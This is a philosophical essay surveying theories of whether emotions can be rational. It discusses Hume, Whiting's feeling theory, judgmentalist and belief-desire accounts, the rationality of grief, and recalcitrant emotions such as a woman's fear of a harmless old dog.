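Pitcher's example of a man whose head aches because he unreasonably believes he has lost his fortune is a harder problem for Collier. If such a belief can make an emotion unreasonable, it should make the headache unreasonable too, unless there is some relevant difference between them.

One possible difference is that we classify emotions by their causes, whereas a headache is still a headache whatever caused it. Collier describes a "hybrid" theory on which a warm glow counts as pride only if thoughts of one's own merits caused it, just as an inflamed patch of skin counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it. He does not think Hume held this theory, but he finds it plausible and cites in support Irwin Goldstein's 2002 defence of a hedonic theory of emotion. Goldstein holds that an emotion is a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, and that the thought behind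 the feeling determines which emotion it is. Fear, for instance, might be an unpleasant feeling that comes from the thought of danger.

How this answers the argument depends on whether the thought is part of the emotion. If it is, fear is more than a feeling, so a hedonic theorist can accept all three premises and the conclusion. If the thought only causes the feeling and is why we call it fear, the theorist has to hold, as Collier does, that a plain feeling can be unreasonable. But naming a feeling for its cause is not enough to make it unreasonable when the cause is. Suppose doctors called headaches that come from worrying about money "fret-aches". Pitcher's man would have a fret-ache, and his worry would be unreasonable, but we still wouldn't call his fret-ache unreasonable.

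A more promising difference is that emotions depend on beliefs to persist as well as to arise, whereas headaches often outlast the worries that produce them. Hume says that passions yield the moment we see that a supposition was false. Calling a fear unreasonable could then be a way of urging someone to drop the belief so that the fear will go too. But a blush may also fade as soon as a person learns that nobody was looking, and we don't call blushes unreasonable. Some fears also persist even when the person correctly believes there is no danger, which Hume's remark seems to rule out. He could reply that a calm desire opposes such a fear, and that people mistake this desire for reason because they hardly feel it. A man who is afraid of a cow he knows to be harmless would then be torn between his fear and a quiet wish to cross the field. That explains why he feels torn, but not why he thinks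 the fear ought to go rather than the wish.

Suppose that Pitcher's man also concludes that he will have to sell his house. This conclusion is unreasonable because it rests on his unreasonable belief that his money is gone, which is his reason for it and not just its cause. People talk about his fear of poverty in the same way. If asked why he is afraid, he will say that his money is gone and offer this as a justification. If it really is one, then the fear can be criticised along with the belief, just as the conclusion about the house can. Collier can offer only a causal link between belief and feeling, and the headache is also caused by a belief. He can still insist that "your fear is unreasonable" is just a short way of criticising the belief, but then he has to explain why we criticise fears in the same words when the belief is sound.

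### Whiting's feelings without objects

Demian Whiting, who has argued since 2006 that emotions are nothing but feelings, denies the first premise. *Emotions as Original Existences* (2020) adopts Hume's phrase and holds that emotions have no objects and represent nothing. *The feeling theory of emotion and the object-directed emotions* (2011) tries to answer the objection that emotions, unlike feelings, are about things. Whiting argues there that fear of a dog combines an emotion, which is a feeling, with a thought about a dog.

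Whiting (2012), in *Are emotions perceptual experiences of value?*, draws his evidence from introspection. When he sees a red apple, the experience presents an apple to him, but when he is frightened, the edgy sensation that runs through his guts and limbs does not present anything dangerous. He thinks it could not do so secretly, because a conscious feeling has no nature beyond the way it feels. He says the same about more sophisticated emotions. A man who realises that he built a fine house may be smug, but the smugness belongs to the realisation and a pleasant sensation together, and the sensation on its own is merely pleasant. In *Consciousness and Emotion*, Whiting suggests that guilt may be a feeling much like anxiety that counts as guilt because thoughts of wrongdoing set it off.

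If emotions are plain feelings, they cannot contradict thoughts. Whiting, in *Some More Reflections on Emotions, Thoughts, and Therapy*, accepts this but still thinks that emotions can go wrong. An anxious person may have accurate thoughts about his situation, none of which conflicts with his anxiety. The emotion may still be at fault because it violates a moral norm or is likely to harm his behaviour or thinking. Whiting concludes that when accurate thoughts arouse the wrong emotion, psychiatrists cannot treat it by correcting the thoughts.

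Collier looks for the fault in an emotion's causes, whereas Whiting often looks for it in the effects. One example may be Sartre's case, discussed in Whiting's *Sartre, James, and the Transformative Power of Emotion*, of a man who reaches for some grapes, finds he cannot reach them, and comes to see them as too green to eat. Sartre thought this change of view was part of the emotion. Whiting replies that the man is frustrated first and that his frustration leads him to the convenient belief. On this view the belief is irrational, and we can blame the frustration for producing it without calling the frustration irrational too.

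### What it costs to deny that emotions are rational

Whiting recognises only moral and practical faults in emotions, which D'Arms and Jacobson distinguished from unfittingness. The employee who decided on the way home that his boss's joke was weak had wronged nobody by being amused, and his amusement did him some good. Whiting seems to have no way to say what was wrong with it, although the employee himself now thinks the joke didn't merit it. Whiting has some sympathy with the view that evaluations express feelings instead of describing facts. If that is right, the employee's second opinion of the joke expresses his present lack of amusement. But he seems to be correcting himself, not just showing that his amusement has worn off.

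Giving up rational criticism of emotions would also change how we understand quarrels. Scott Kimbrough argues against Jesse Prinz, who, like James, takes emotions to be perceptions of bodily states. Kimbrough uses P. F. Strawson's distinction between the "participant attitude", which we take in ordinary dealings with people, and the "objective attitude" of scientific study. The distinction also applies to Whiting's view. If a friend is angry with me, I ask what I did, and then I apologise or try to show her that she is mistaken. If her anger were only a sensation, I might seem to be just trying to make it stop, as if I were offering her an aspirin for a headache.

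Whiting can reply that when I argue with someone who is angry, I am disputing the thoughts that arouse the anger, and those thoughts can be mistaken. This is a good answer for most quarrels, which are about what somebody did or meant. It works less well when we agree about what was done and meant, and disagree only about whether it is worth being angry over. That weakness might be acceptable if Whiting's introspective evidence were beyond dispute, but it is not.

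Tom Cochrane disputes this in *The double intentionality of emotional experience*. He argues that an emotion does not need bodily feelings, but that when they occur they represent a "state of self", a sense of how one's body is prepared to deal with its surroundings. He defended the distinction between emotions and bodily feelings in *Replies to Hatzimoysis, Hufendiek and Sievers, Majeed, Gerrans, and Whiting* (2024), which responds to commentaries on his book *The Emotional Mind*. Content of this kind would not be enough to restore the ordinary criticism of anger, though, because that criticism needs feelings directed at the wrong itself, and here, as on Tye's theory, the feeling could be accurate when nobody had done anything wrong.

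Even if Whiting is right that emotions represent nothing, it also takes a further premise to conclude that no standard of reason applies to them. Hume's premise was that only what represents can be contrary to reason, which is open to doubt. Applause doesn't represent anything, but it can be undeserved, and an audience can have bad reasons for it. Whiting might reply that people actively applaud, whereas they undergo emotions passively. But people who see rain through the window don't choose to believe that it is raining, and that belief is as open to rational assessment as any other.

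## The claim that an emotion is as rational as its beliefs and desires

Philosophers who think that beliefs are part of emotions can answer Pitcher's example by saying that a man's fear of poverty contains his unreasonable belief that he has lost his fortune, but his headache does not. Some of them therefore accept the reduction thesis, the claim that an emotion's rationality is just the rationality of the other propositional attitudes involved in it, such as beliefs and desires.

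The word "other" is there because a fear that the bank will fail may itself count as a propositional attitude. If we could include that fear, the thesis would be trivially true, since every fear is as rational as itself. We should include only attitudes that we can assess without first deciding whether the emotion is rational. The judgment that the bank is in trouble qualifies, because we can assess it whether or not anybody is afraid.

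The thesis has two versions. On the piecemeal version, an emotion is rational if and only if each attitude involved in it is rational on its own. The relational version also requires the attitudes to be rational in relation to one another. Suppose a neighbour's tree falls on Ann's car in a storm, and she believes, on good evidence, that nobody could have prevented it. She also wants the neighbour fined, which is reasonable because he has been dumping rubbish in the river. If her anger about the car consisted of that belief and that desire, it would be rational on the piecemeal version. But it is plainly unreasonable, because the belief gives her no reason to want him fined.

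Both versions imply that two emotions are equally rational if they involve the same beliefs and desires, held on the same evidence and related in the same way. Any fault in one set of attitudes would also be a fault in the other, and the thesis allows no other source of irrationality. The comparison has to include the evidence because two investors may both believe that the market will crash, one after studying company accounts and the other after reading a horoscope. A single pair of emotions that differed in rationality while their attitudes matched in these ways would refute the thesis. Failing to find such a pair would not prove it, since emotions might have a standard of their own that always agreed with the standards for beliefs and desires.

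### Emotions as judgments

The thesis is easiest to apply if emotions are judgments. Scarantino (2010), in *Insights and Blindspots of the Cognitivist Theory of Emotions*, treats Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum as the leading judgmentalists. In one of Solomon's examples, a man is angry at John for taking his car, and his anger is simply his judgment that John has wronged him. Nussbaum identifies emotions with value judgments, and holds that the right judgments are both necessary and sufficient for an emotion.

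On this view, we assess the man's anger by assessing his judgment. The judgment is false if John never took the car, or took it with permission. It is unwarranted if the man's only evidence is that John looks shifty. The man might also have the facts right but be mistaken in thinking it wrong to borrow a car without asking from a brother who has always shared everything. Whiting has difficulty with quarrels of this kind, in which both sides agree about what happened, whereas a judgmentalist can say that one side has made a false evaluative judgment.

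In his chapter of *Philosophy and the Emotions* (2003, edited by Hatzimoysis), Solomon says that an emotion is a complex of judgments. Shame, for example, involves judgments about responsibility, and contempt involves judgments about comparative status. When an emotion involves several judgments, the difference between the two versions of the thesis begins to matter. A man might despise a colleague for being lazy and also for working so hard that she makes everyone else look bad. He may have some evidence for each charge, but his contempt is unreasonable because he can't be right about both.

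### Pride as the conclusion of a syllogism

Belief-desire theorists give desire the role that judgmentalists give to evaluative judgment. According to Deigh, they follow Donald Davidson, who explained actions and emotions by pairs of beliefs and desires that fit together like the premises of an argument. For example, someone opens a window because she wants fresh air and believes that opening it will let some in. Davidson uses "desire" broadly, for any favourable or unfavourable attitude, including those too weak to move anyone to act.

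He applied this model to pride in an essay on Hume. On his analysis, as Deigh states it, a proud person believes that he has a certain feature and approves of people who have it. We can set out a man's pride in his house as follows:

1. Anyone who owns a beautiful house deserves admiration for it.
2. I own a beautiful house.
3. So I deserve admiration for it.

The conclusion expresses the man's approval of himself. Craig DeLancey points out in his lecture notes *PHL471* that Davidson treats this approval as a judgment and denies Hume's claim that pride requires a pleasant feeling. DeLancey adds that a person need not admire the thing he is proud of. He could be proud of an ugly house because he takes it as a sign that he isn't materialistic. His first premise would then be about people who are content to live in ugly houses.

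The second premise is an ordinary belief, and it may be false because the house is hideous or belongs to the man's sister. It may also be true but poorly supported. Suppose an uncle left him the house, but he believes it is his only because the uncle once hinted at leaving it to him.

Pride in one's country's fine climate was an awkward case for Collier. On Davidson's model, such pride is silly because of a mistake in the first premise, which expresses the proud person's approval of anyone whose country has fine weather. However, Davidson wavered over whether sentences like this premise express beliefs or desires. If they express beliefs, the approval may be false, but if they express desires, it is less clear that it can be mistaken at all.

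The reasoning can also fail when both premises are acceptable. Suppose a woman thinks that anyone who has built a fortune deserves admiration, and knows that her distant cousin has built one. It follows that her cousin deserves admiration, but not that she does. If she is proud of herself anyway, the fault is in the step from the premises to the conclusion, so only the relational version can explain what is wrong.

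Joel Marks, Robert Gordon and O. H. Green developed similar theories. Marks and Green identify emotions with combinations of beliefs and desires, and Marks adds that the desire must be strong. Green's *The Emotions* (1992) treats the rational properties of emotions as one of the main facts that a theory has to explain. Gordon applies the model only to certain emotions. He also distinguishes fear, which is about a possibility, from anger, which is about something the person takes to be a fact. So it may be reasonable to fear a burglary on evidence much too weak to justify anger about one. The approach still has defenders, including Bonard, who argues in *The Belief–Desire Appraisal Theory of Emotion* that rapid, low-level evaluations operate on pairs of beliefs and desires and drive the bodily changes, feelings and urges in an emotion.

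Solomon calls Davidson's analysis absurd because it leaves out the pride. A homeowner might accept all three lines of the syllogism without feeling proud. Grant, in *Emotion, Cognition and Feeling*, raises a similar difficulty for judgmentalists, since a person can believe that a dangerous snake is slithering towards him and feel no fear. Solomon once replied that an emotion is a whole system of judgments, and that nobody could make all of them without having the emotion. Grant thinks this begs the question, because in a simple case the judgment that the snake is dangerous might be the only relevant one.

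Grant's example is a good reason to doubt that emotions consist entirely of judgments, but the reduction thesis could still be true. The calm man may lack only a churning stomach, which can't be rational or irrational. Fear would then contain something besides attitudes, but its rationality would come only from the attitudes.

### A belief the person need not hold

In Greenspan's description of judgmentalism, each type of emotion corresponds to a judgment. Anger, for example, corresponds to the judgment that someone has wronged you and deserves punishment. Greenspan also describes a variant on which a person can have a rational emotion without believing the corresponding judgment, because the emotion is appropriate if that judgment would be warranted as a belief.

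Suppose a woman walking home at night hears footsteps that speed up whenever she does. She is afraid, although she hasn't decided whether anyone is following her. On this variant, her fear is appropriate if her evidence would justify the belief that she is in danger. The variant also applies to a man who fears a dog he knows to be harmless. His fear is inappropriate because a belief that he is in danger would be unwarranted, and we can say this without attributing two contradictory beliefs to him.

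The variant fails the test because it explains the rationality of emotions by the standards for belief, not by the beliefs that people actually have. Two walkers might both be afraid without having formed any belief about danger, though only one of them has evidence that would justify such a belief. The variant also leaves open a question that the reduction thesis answers. If a belief in danger is no part of the woman's fear, why should her fear have to meet the standard for that belief? The natural reply is that fear itself presents her situation as dangerous, but then fear has a content of its own that we can assess.

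### Reasons for accepting the thesis

People usually defend their emotions by citing what they believe. An investor who fears that the market will fall can explain what she thinks about interest rates and company debts. Deigh rejects the cognitivist account of rationality as a general account, but agrees that whether a fear like hers is reasonable depends on whether her beliefs are sound. If someone shows her that she has misread the figures, she will probably calm down.

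The thesis explains this without any new standard, since we already assess beliefs for evidence and consistency and have some idea of how desires and beliefs should fit together in action. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emotion describes a general tendency in twentieth-century philosophy and psychology to absorb emotions into better-understood mental categories. Economic models of rational choice, for instance, in effect treat an emotion as a kind of belief or desire.

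But the investor's defence shows only that her beliefs are her reasons for being afraid, not that her fear is rational whenever those beliefs are. People also defend one belief by citing others, and they can reason badly from good premises. The investor may be right about interest rates and still be wrong to conclude that the market will fall. Her fear could likewise be a further response to her beliefs, and she could get that response wrong too. The relational version allows for bad steps from one of her attitudes to another, but not for a bad step from her attitudes to her fear. The main point in dispute is whether people ever make that second kind of mistake.

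### Whether a desire can be irrational

A football supporter might despair for a week because his team has lost a friendly match. He knows the score and knows that the match didn't count towards anything. If he is irrational, it is in wanting a victory so badly. Hume thought that no desire is unreasonable in the strict sense. A belief-desire theorist who agrees with him has to accept that the supporter's despair is rational. Green can avoid this conclusion because he holds that desires as well as beliefs can make an emotion irrational. Deigh describes the claim about desires as the more controversial one.

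What this reply commits the reductionist to depends on what makes a desire irrational. A desire might be irrational because it rests on a false belief or conflicts with the person's other desires. These faults require no new standard, but the supporter's desire may have neither. The reductionist could say instead that a friendly match isn't worth caring about so much. But that judges his desire by the value of its object, which is very close to asking whether his despair fits what he has lost. The reductionist can then no longer claim to do without a standard of that sort.

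Donald Gustafson used a belief-desire theory to argue that grief is always irrational, as Cholbi (2016) explains in *Grief's Rationality, Backward and Forward*. A woman who grieves for her husband believes that he is dead and desires that he not be dead. If her belief is true, her desire cannot be satisfied, and Gustafson calls such a belief and desire incompatible. He assesses emotions strategically, by whether a person can satisfy the desires in the emotion given what she believes. Nothing the widow does will satisfy her desire, so her grief is irrational. Gustafson thinks that sorrow is not irrational in this way because a sorrowful person merely wishes that the dead person were alive, and a wish does not move anyone to act.

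Whether the widow's grief is rational can depend on which version of the thesis one accepts. She has excellent evidence that her husband is dead, and wanting him alive is not unreasonable in itself, so on the piecemeal version her grief could be perfectly rational. Gustafson finds it irrational because of how the belief and the desire are related.

Yet the relation he describes is common. If I believe that it is raining and want it not to be raining now, my desire must also go unsatisfied if my belief is true. No one thinks I am irrational, though I would be if I tried to stop the rain by shouting at it. The widow's desire differs in that nothing will ever satisfy it, but it isn't obvious that she is irrational to have it as long as she doesn't act on it in hopeless ways. Gustafson proposes that she make her belief and desire fit each other again. Unless she persuaded herself that her husband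 is alive, she could do this only by ceasing to want him back.

Cholbi's reply begins with his contingency constraint. Some episodes of grief are rational and others are not, so no account should make grief rational or irrational by nature. He also denies that everyone who grieves has the desire Gustafson describes. A Christian may grieve for someone she believes is in heaven without wanting to bring him back. A man may agree with his terminally ill wife that she would be better off dead, and still grieve when she dies. A defender of Gustafson could answer that the husband still wants her alive and healthy. Cholbi considers this answer and says it would show at most that we also grieve over other losses, such as the loss of her health. His response seems hasty, because wanting her alive and healthy includes wanting her not to be dead.

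His point about what mourners do is more persuasive. Mourners sort through belongings, tell stories about the dead person and carry out the will. They don't usually do these things to bring anyone back, and on Gustafson's account it is hard to see why these acts are part of grief.

Gustafson might choose a different desire. *Grief*, which defends grief as an Aristotelian virtue, mentions a desire to pay the dead person's memory the homage it deserves, which a mourner can satisfy. Cholbi considers a desire for closure. Since closure means no longer grieving, this desire never conflicts with the belief that the person is dead, so grief would never be strategically irrational. He concludes that any belief-desire pair that defines grief will either always be satisfiable or never be. This is a serious problem for purely strategic accounts, but less serious for the reduction thesis, since a reductionist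 can also call grief irrational when the belief behind it is unwarranted, as when someone mourns a sailor because of a rumour.

Cholbi himself holds that grief is about the relationship that the death has transformed, and that it is rational mainly because it fits that loss. He adapts a published case of a widow, Mary, whose husband John died three weeks after his cancer diagnosis. Nine months later she still visits his grave every day, counts the days since he died and rings his answering machine to hear his voice. She has the conflict that Gustafson describes, and Cholbi agrees that her grief is not wholly rational, but he thinks it fits what she has lost.

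He then imagines that Mary has the same beliefs about John and their marriage, but skips his funeral, rarely thinks of him and tells her counsellor that all is well. None of her desires conflicts with her beliefs, but her response is badly out of proportion to what she has lost. The two Marys have different desires, so the case does not fail the test. A reductionist can say that the second Mary lacks desires she ought to have, such as a desire to commemorate John. Cholbi agrees, but says she ought to have them because of what the loss means. On his view, a mourner's desires get their rationality from her attitude to the loss, so they cannot be what makes that attitude rational.

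### Whether emotions have to contain thoughts

The argument against feeling theories encouraged many philosophers to become cognitivists. They reasoned that emotions must contain something that can be unreasonable, and beliefs and judgments were the obvious candidates. Deigh disputes two assumptions that this inference requires: that every emotion is open to rational assessment, and that an emotion can be unreasonable only by containing a thought.

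Deigh cites the fears of antelopes and babies against the first requirement. One reply is that these creatures do have the concept of danger, either from birth or from experience. Deigh answers that detecting something is different from having a concept of it. Wild geese sense changes in the weather without having a concept of seasons, and many people can hear a sharp or a flat without knowing what a half step is. He also doubts that antelopes detect danger as such. An antelope bolts from a lion but wouldn't bolt from a live grenade. It probably detects a narrow range of sights, sounds and smells that natural selection has made frightening.

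A cognitivist might reply that her theory is only about adult human beings. Deigh thinks psychologists may reasonably study adult minds separately, because as people learn to speak, they build up a system of beliefs that comes to affect nearly everything they experience. But this shows only that an adult's beliefs are always present when she is afraid, not that they are an essential part of her fear. Although we can't understand a fear of falling share prices without mentioning beliefs about money, we can understand someone's fear as she looks over a precipice whatever she believes about her safety.

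Deigh's precipice example is also a counterexample to the second requirement, since he thinks this fear is unreasonable only because it does not yield to a sound belief. Many early emotions come to yield as a child learns to tell what is harmful from what is merely scary, and what is rotten from what merely tastes foul. Large dogs may then make her uneasy without frightening her, and she may still dislike liver without finding it disgusting. If Deigh is right, adult emotions can be open to rational criticism because reason has shaped them, even if some began without any thoughts.

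Solomon and Nussbaum would say that animals and infants make judgments. Solomon thinks animals judge whether things are worth eating, chasing or courting, although they never put these judgments into words. Nussbaum starts from the Stoic idea that judging is assenting to an appearance, but she counts any creature's acceptance of the way things seem as assent.

Scarantino objects that judgmentalists are stretching the word "judgment". When critics point out that emotions can be unconscious, involve bodily feelings or move people to act without any separate desire, judgmentalists reply that the same is true of judgments. He calls this the Elastic Strategy. His test case is "blindfright", or fear of something that a person is not aware of seeing. In one experiment, researchers showed people with a snake phobia a picture of a snake, then replaced it with another image so quickly that the participants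 could not report seeing the snake. Their skin conductance still rose, as it does in fear. Scarantino expects judgmentalists to say that a part of the brain beneath the cortex has judged that there is danger. He thinks that a theory with such a flexible notion of judgment is trivially true at best and impossible to refute at worst.

Stretching the notion of judgment also weakens the explanation of rationality that made judgmentalism attractive. We understand how a judgment can be unreasonable because people make judgments on evidence and can withdraw them when the evidence changes. If a judgment need not involve concepts, awareness or any ability to withhold assent, calling fear a judgment no longer explains why fear can be unreasonable. Scarantino quotes Nussbaum as saying that where the emotion is missing, we may conclude that the judgment is "not fully or not really there". If we can recognise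 the judgment only by finding the emotion, we cannot assess the judgment first and then use it to explain the emotion's rationality, as the reduction thesis requires.

### Love and other emotions directed at things

Some emotions do not seem to have propositions as their objects. In Solomon's example, the objects of Fred's love and hate are Mary and spinach, not propositions about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that no proposition, however complex, may capture what someone loves about Mary. Deigh extends the point to emotions that we report with a "that" clause, such as Henny Penny's fear that the end is near. She may believe that proposition, but she fears the end itself. Deigh thinks it would be crazy to fear a proposition.

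Grant replies that few cognitivists ever took emotions to be attitudes to propositions. He thinks the criticism clearly works against Davidson, but not against Solomon, who rejects that idea himself. The reduction thesis does not require emotions to be attitudes to propositions either. Fred's love could have Mary as its object and still involve beliefs about her and desires for her company, and its rationality could depend entirely on those beliefs and desires.

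But we probably don't assess love in this way. Grant says that he might know a woman to have everything that makes a person worthy of love and not be in love with her. No one would accuse him of a mistake, or accuse another man who had exactly the same beliefs about her and did fall in love. Since neither man is irrational, they are not a counterexample to the test, but they suggest that beliefs about someone's merits may permit love without ever requiring it.

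Erotic longing may not be open to rational assessment at all. Deigh complains that cognitivists tend to write about love as if it were a kind of friendship, and so overlook how little sexual passion responds to reason. He quotes a passage in which Proust describes a traveller's longing for strangers he glimpses from a carriage at dusk. The traveller has very poor evidence that any of them is beautiful. If his longing were only as rational as his belief in their beauty, it would be unreasonable, but Deigh thinks we can understand it without attributing any belief to him. A reductionist could reply that such longings are neither rational nor irrational, and that her thesis concerns only emotions that can be rationally assessed. She would then need to explain why some emotions can be assessed this way and others can't.

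### How much separates the thesis from Hume

Hume and the reductionists agree that when we call a fear unreasonable, the fault is in a belief. They disagree about whether the belief is part of the fear. When a householder fears a burglar who isn't there, Hume finds fault only with the householder's judgment, while a judgmentalist, who thinks the fear is that judgment, finds fault with the fear too.

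Broad thought that being angry with someone is thinking angrily about him, whereas James thought that it is feeling hot and agitated in response to a thought about him. Deigh considers this difference largely verbal, since both accepted that angry people have the thought and the feeling. Hume and a judgmentalist could likewise agree about everything going on in the householder's mind and differ only over how much of it to call fear.

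Where this boundary lies still matters for explaining why an unreasonable belief makes a fear unreasonable but not a headache. Marks and Green can say that the fear contains the belief. Georges Rey and John Searle cannot say this so easily because, according to Deigh, they use beliefs and desires to explain emotions but deny that emotions are just combinations of the two. If the belief only causes the fear, they face the same problem as Hume. They might answer that the fear, unlike a headache, follows from beliefs and desires as a conclusion follows from premises. But a conclusion has its own content, and a person can draw it badly from good premises. If fears are like conclusions in this respect, someone could have reasonable beliefs and desires and still be unreasonably afraid.

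Such a case could supply the pair of emotions that the test rules out. It would count against Hume as well as the reductionists, since he too could not explain why one of two people with the same judgments was being unreasonable and the other was not.

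## Emotions that persist against one's own judgment

A woman named Clara has been afraid of dogs since a rabid one bit her. She is even afraid of her neighbour's dog Fido, who is old, arthritic and toothless. She knows that Fido couldn't hurt her and readily says so, but she is still frightened when he approaches her at the gate. The example is adapted from Patricia Greenspan, and philosophers have argued over cases like it since the 1980s.

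In their 2003 essay for the Hatzimoysis collection, D'Arms and Jacobson call an emotion recalcitrant when a person has it despite making a judgment that is in tension with it. Fear is the usual example, but people also feel guilty while thinking they were not at fault, or ashamed of something they think does not reflect badly on them.

Perhaps Clara does believe that Fido is dangerous. Jones (2012), in *Reply to Nancy Daukas*, takes this possibility seriously because judging is not quite the same as believing. A judgment is an act of assent at a particular moment, whereas a belief is a large set of dispositions to say certain things, draw certain inferences and take certain precautions. Clara could sincerely assent to "Fido is harmless" and still have the dispositions of someone who believes he is dangerous. But she lacks most of those dispositions. Although she keeps away from Fido, she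 doesn't say that he is dangerous or warn other people about him. Similarly, D'Arms and Jacobson note that people who are afraid of flying don't worry when their friends fly.

Or perhaps Clara is afraid of the panic she has learned to expect near dogs, rather than of Fido. Her fear would then fit its object, since the panic is a real prospect. D'Arms and Jacobson allow that this may be true of some phobias. But it describes Clara less naturally when Fido comes round a corner and frightens her before she has time to expect anything.

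### The argument against reduction

If Clara's fear is what it seems to be, it makes trouble for the reduction thesis:

1. Clara's fear of Fido is irrational.
2. Her beliefs and desires about Fido are reasonable and fit together. She believes on good evidence that he is harmless, and she wants not to be bitten.
3. According to the reduction thesis, her fear can be irrational only if there is something wrong with her other attitudes or with the relations among them.
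4. So the reduction thesis is false.

Her husband may believe the same things about Fido on the same evidence, and want just as much not to be bitten, but feel only tenderness for the old dog. His tenderness is reasonable and her fear isn't, a difference the thesis seems to rule out.

Deigh says that the fear at the precipice has failed to yield to a sound belief, and the same is true of Clara's fear. He remarks that people can be unreasonable by not listening to reason as well as by talking nonsense, so Clara's fear can be unreasonable even if it involves no nonsense.

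D'Arms and Jacobson agree, but they think Deigh hasn't explained why such a fear should yield to a belief. He calls it a tropism, which is an involuntary reaction, like a plant's turning towards the light. They answer that people have some control over their emotions, and that emotions move them to act, so people have to ask what their emotions are about and whether to endorse them. When Clara says that she shouldn't be afraid, she is refusing to endorse her fear's evaluation of Fido. If that is right, the "should" comes from a standard of fittingness that applies to the fear itself.

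D'Arms and Jacobson argue that some emotions persist against judgment because people evaluate things both through emotional mechanisms that do not depend on language and through conceptual thought, and the two can disagree for years. The most common phobias, for example, concern things like snakes, insects and heights, which endangered our ancestors. By contrast, nobody goes on feeling homesick when she knows that she is at home. D'Arms and Jacobson infer that an emotion which essentially involves a particular thought, as homesickness does, cannot persist against judgment for long. They include resentment in this class because it involves the thought that someone has wronged you. But in the same collection, Karen Jones says that people do resent others who they sincerely judge have done nothing to deserve it. D'Arms and Jacobson would say that these people feel only anger, but then recalcitrant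 resentment may be rare mainly because of how they define resentment.

### Too much conflict or too little

Bennett Helm argued in 2001, in a passage quoted in Majeed's *What Not to Make of Recalcitrant Emotions*, that theories of emotion face a two-sided problem. Judgmentalists find too strong a conflict between Clara's fear and her judgment, while their opponents seem unable to find any.

If fear is a judgment that something is dangerous, Clara judges both that Fido is dangerous and that he isn't. This seems to misdescribe her irrationality. If someone told us that a shop was both open and shut, we would not know what she thought, but we do know what Clara thinks about Fido. Greenspan objects that, to be charitable, we must not attribute contradictory beliefs to people when we can make better sense of them. Grzankowski, in *Navigating Recalcitrant Emotions*, adds that people usually revise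 their beliefs easily when they learn something new. If emotions were beliefs, cases like Clara's should be fairly rare, but they are common.

Perceptual theorists instead treat fear as a perception of danger. A pencil half in water still looks bent to people who know it is straight, and the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them equal. On this view, Fido likewise still seems dangerous to Clara, which explains why her fear persists. But Clara seems irrational for fearing Fido, while nobody is irrational for seeing a bent pencil.

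Deigh objects to the comparison on different grounds. He argues that danger is not a sensory property, so there can't be an illusion of it as there can be of water on a dry road. Something can look scary directly, because of its shape or the way it moves, but we have to infer that it is dangerous. A perceptual theorist will deny that perceiving a value requires a sense organ for it, but even if that is right, the theorist still has to explain what is wrong with Clara.

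Grzankowski points out that the conflict can arise even when the fear isn't stubborn. Someone turns a corner, sees a large, brightly coloured snake and is afraid. Then she recognises the pattern of a harmless species that mimics a venomous one, and her fear subsides, as it should. But while she is still afraid, she is already under pressure to give up her fear, just as Clara is. So when Deigh says that a fear has failed to yield, he describes someone not meeting this demand, but he doesn't explain why the demand exists.

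### Where the fault might lie

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martha Nussbaum thinks that people can hold contradictory judgments at the same time, and that this explains recalcitrance. On this view, Clara holds two contradictory judgments about Fido, and the fault lies in the false one, which constitutes her fear. A defender of this view can add that ordinary people are much less consistent than philosophical ideals of rationality require. Majeed mentions another defence, on which people accept the conflicting contents under different concepts. For example, someone who knows no chemistry can believe that a glass contains water and deny that it contains H2O. But Clara doesn't seem to be ignorant of anything comparable, since the harm she fears from Fido is the same harm she says he can't do.

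Other philosophers question whether a person's beliefs form a single coherent system. Synthese's *Emotional Recalcitrance*, a call for papers with a deadline in January 2027, cites Goffin (2022), Pendoley (2023) and Sacco (2025) for this challenge. Clara might have one belief about Fido that guides what she says and another that guides her reaction at the gate. This would make her contradiction less bizarre and would fit Jones's observation that she doesn't warn anyone about Fido, since the belief at the gate might not affect what she says. But the less it affects her speech and reasoning, the less reason there is to call it a belief, and judgmentalists need it to be one to explain how her fear can be unreasonable.

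Christine Tappolet, who holds a perceptual theory, compares recalcitrant emotions to illusions. Her example is someone who fears a transparent platform over the Grand Canyon while judging it to be safe. She argues that such fear seems irrational because emotions are plastic, meaning that people can change what frightens them over time. On her view, the conflict between fear and judgment is a sign that the person may have a faulty emotional disposition, which they ought to try to change.

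Grzankowski thinks this leaves out the conflict between the emotion and the judgment. If Clara's fear were right and her judgment wrong, the two would conflict just as much, but she would have no obvious reason to change her emotional dispositions. Someone who notices that one of her faculties works badly and does nothing about it may be negligent, but she is not inconsistent, just as a person who puts off buying glasses is not irrational each time she sees a blur.

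Sabine Döring, who coined the phrase "conflict without contradiction", denies that Clara's fear is irrational. She considers two requirements: that a person not judge both that something is so and that it isn't, and that she intend to do whatever she believes she ought to do. Clara can be afraid of Fido without violating either. But if she thinks she ought to go to her neighbour's birthday party and stays at home because Fido will be there, she is acting against her own judgment, and Döring would call that irrational. Clara would also be irrational if her fear led her to draw conclusions from the judgment that Fido is dangerous.

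In *Preparing for the worst*, Armitage (2025) accepts most of this but corrects the account of reasoning. At the party, Clara might work out which way to run if Fido attacked. To do this, she only has to treat an attack as a real possibility for the purposes of her plan, without judging that Fido is dangerous. Armitage calls this accepting a proposition without believing it. People often have good reasons to do that. A host deciding how much food to buy may assume that every guest will turn up, because running out would be worse than having leftovers. Clara has no such reason to plan for an attack by a toothless dog, so Armitage finds her reasoning practically irrational even though it contains no contradiction.

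Neither Döring nor Armitage finds anything irrational in Clara if she goes to the party, strokes Fido and makes no plans to escape. Many people would say she was being brave about an irrational fear. Majeed notes that Döring's conclusion depends on viewing rationality as coherence. If rationality also involves responding correctly to reasons, Clara may be irrational just because she fears something she has no reason to fear.

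Brady, in *The irrationality of recalcitrant emotions* (2009), tries to find a fault in Clara that remains even when she resists her fear. Fear prepares her to fight or flee and keeps her on the lookout for threats, which wastes her attention and energy, since she thinks there is no threat. It also inclines her to accept a view of Fido that she has already rejected. Brady therefore locates the fault in her practical inclinations and her inclinations to believe, not in any contradictory judgment.

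But an inclination is probably not enough to make someone irrational. Armitage imagines someone who watches a campfire and briefly feels inclined to put his hand in the flames. Doing so would be irrational, but he isn't irrational just for feeling the inclination, and he deserves some credit for resisting it. Grzankowski adds that the Müller-Lyer lines also incline people to believe something they have already rejected, yet nobody blames them for that. He also thinks wasting energy is the wrong sort of failing, because Clara's fault seems to be that she is inconsistent, not that she is impractical.

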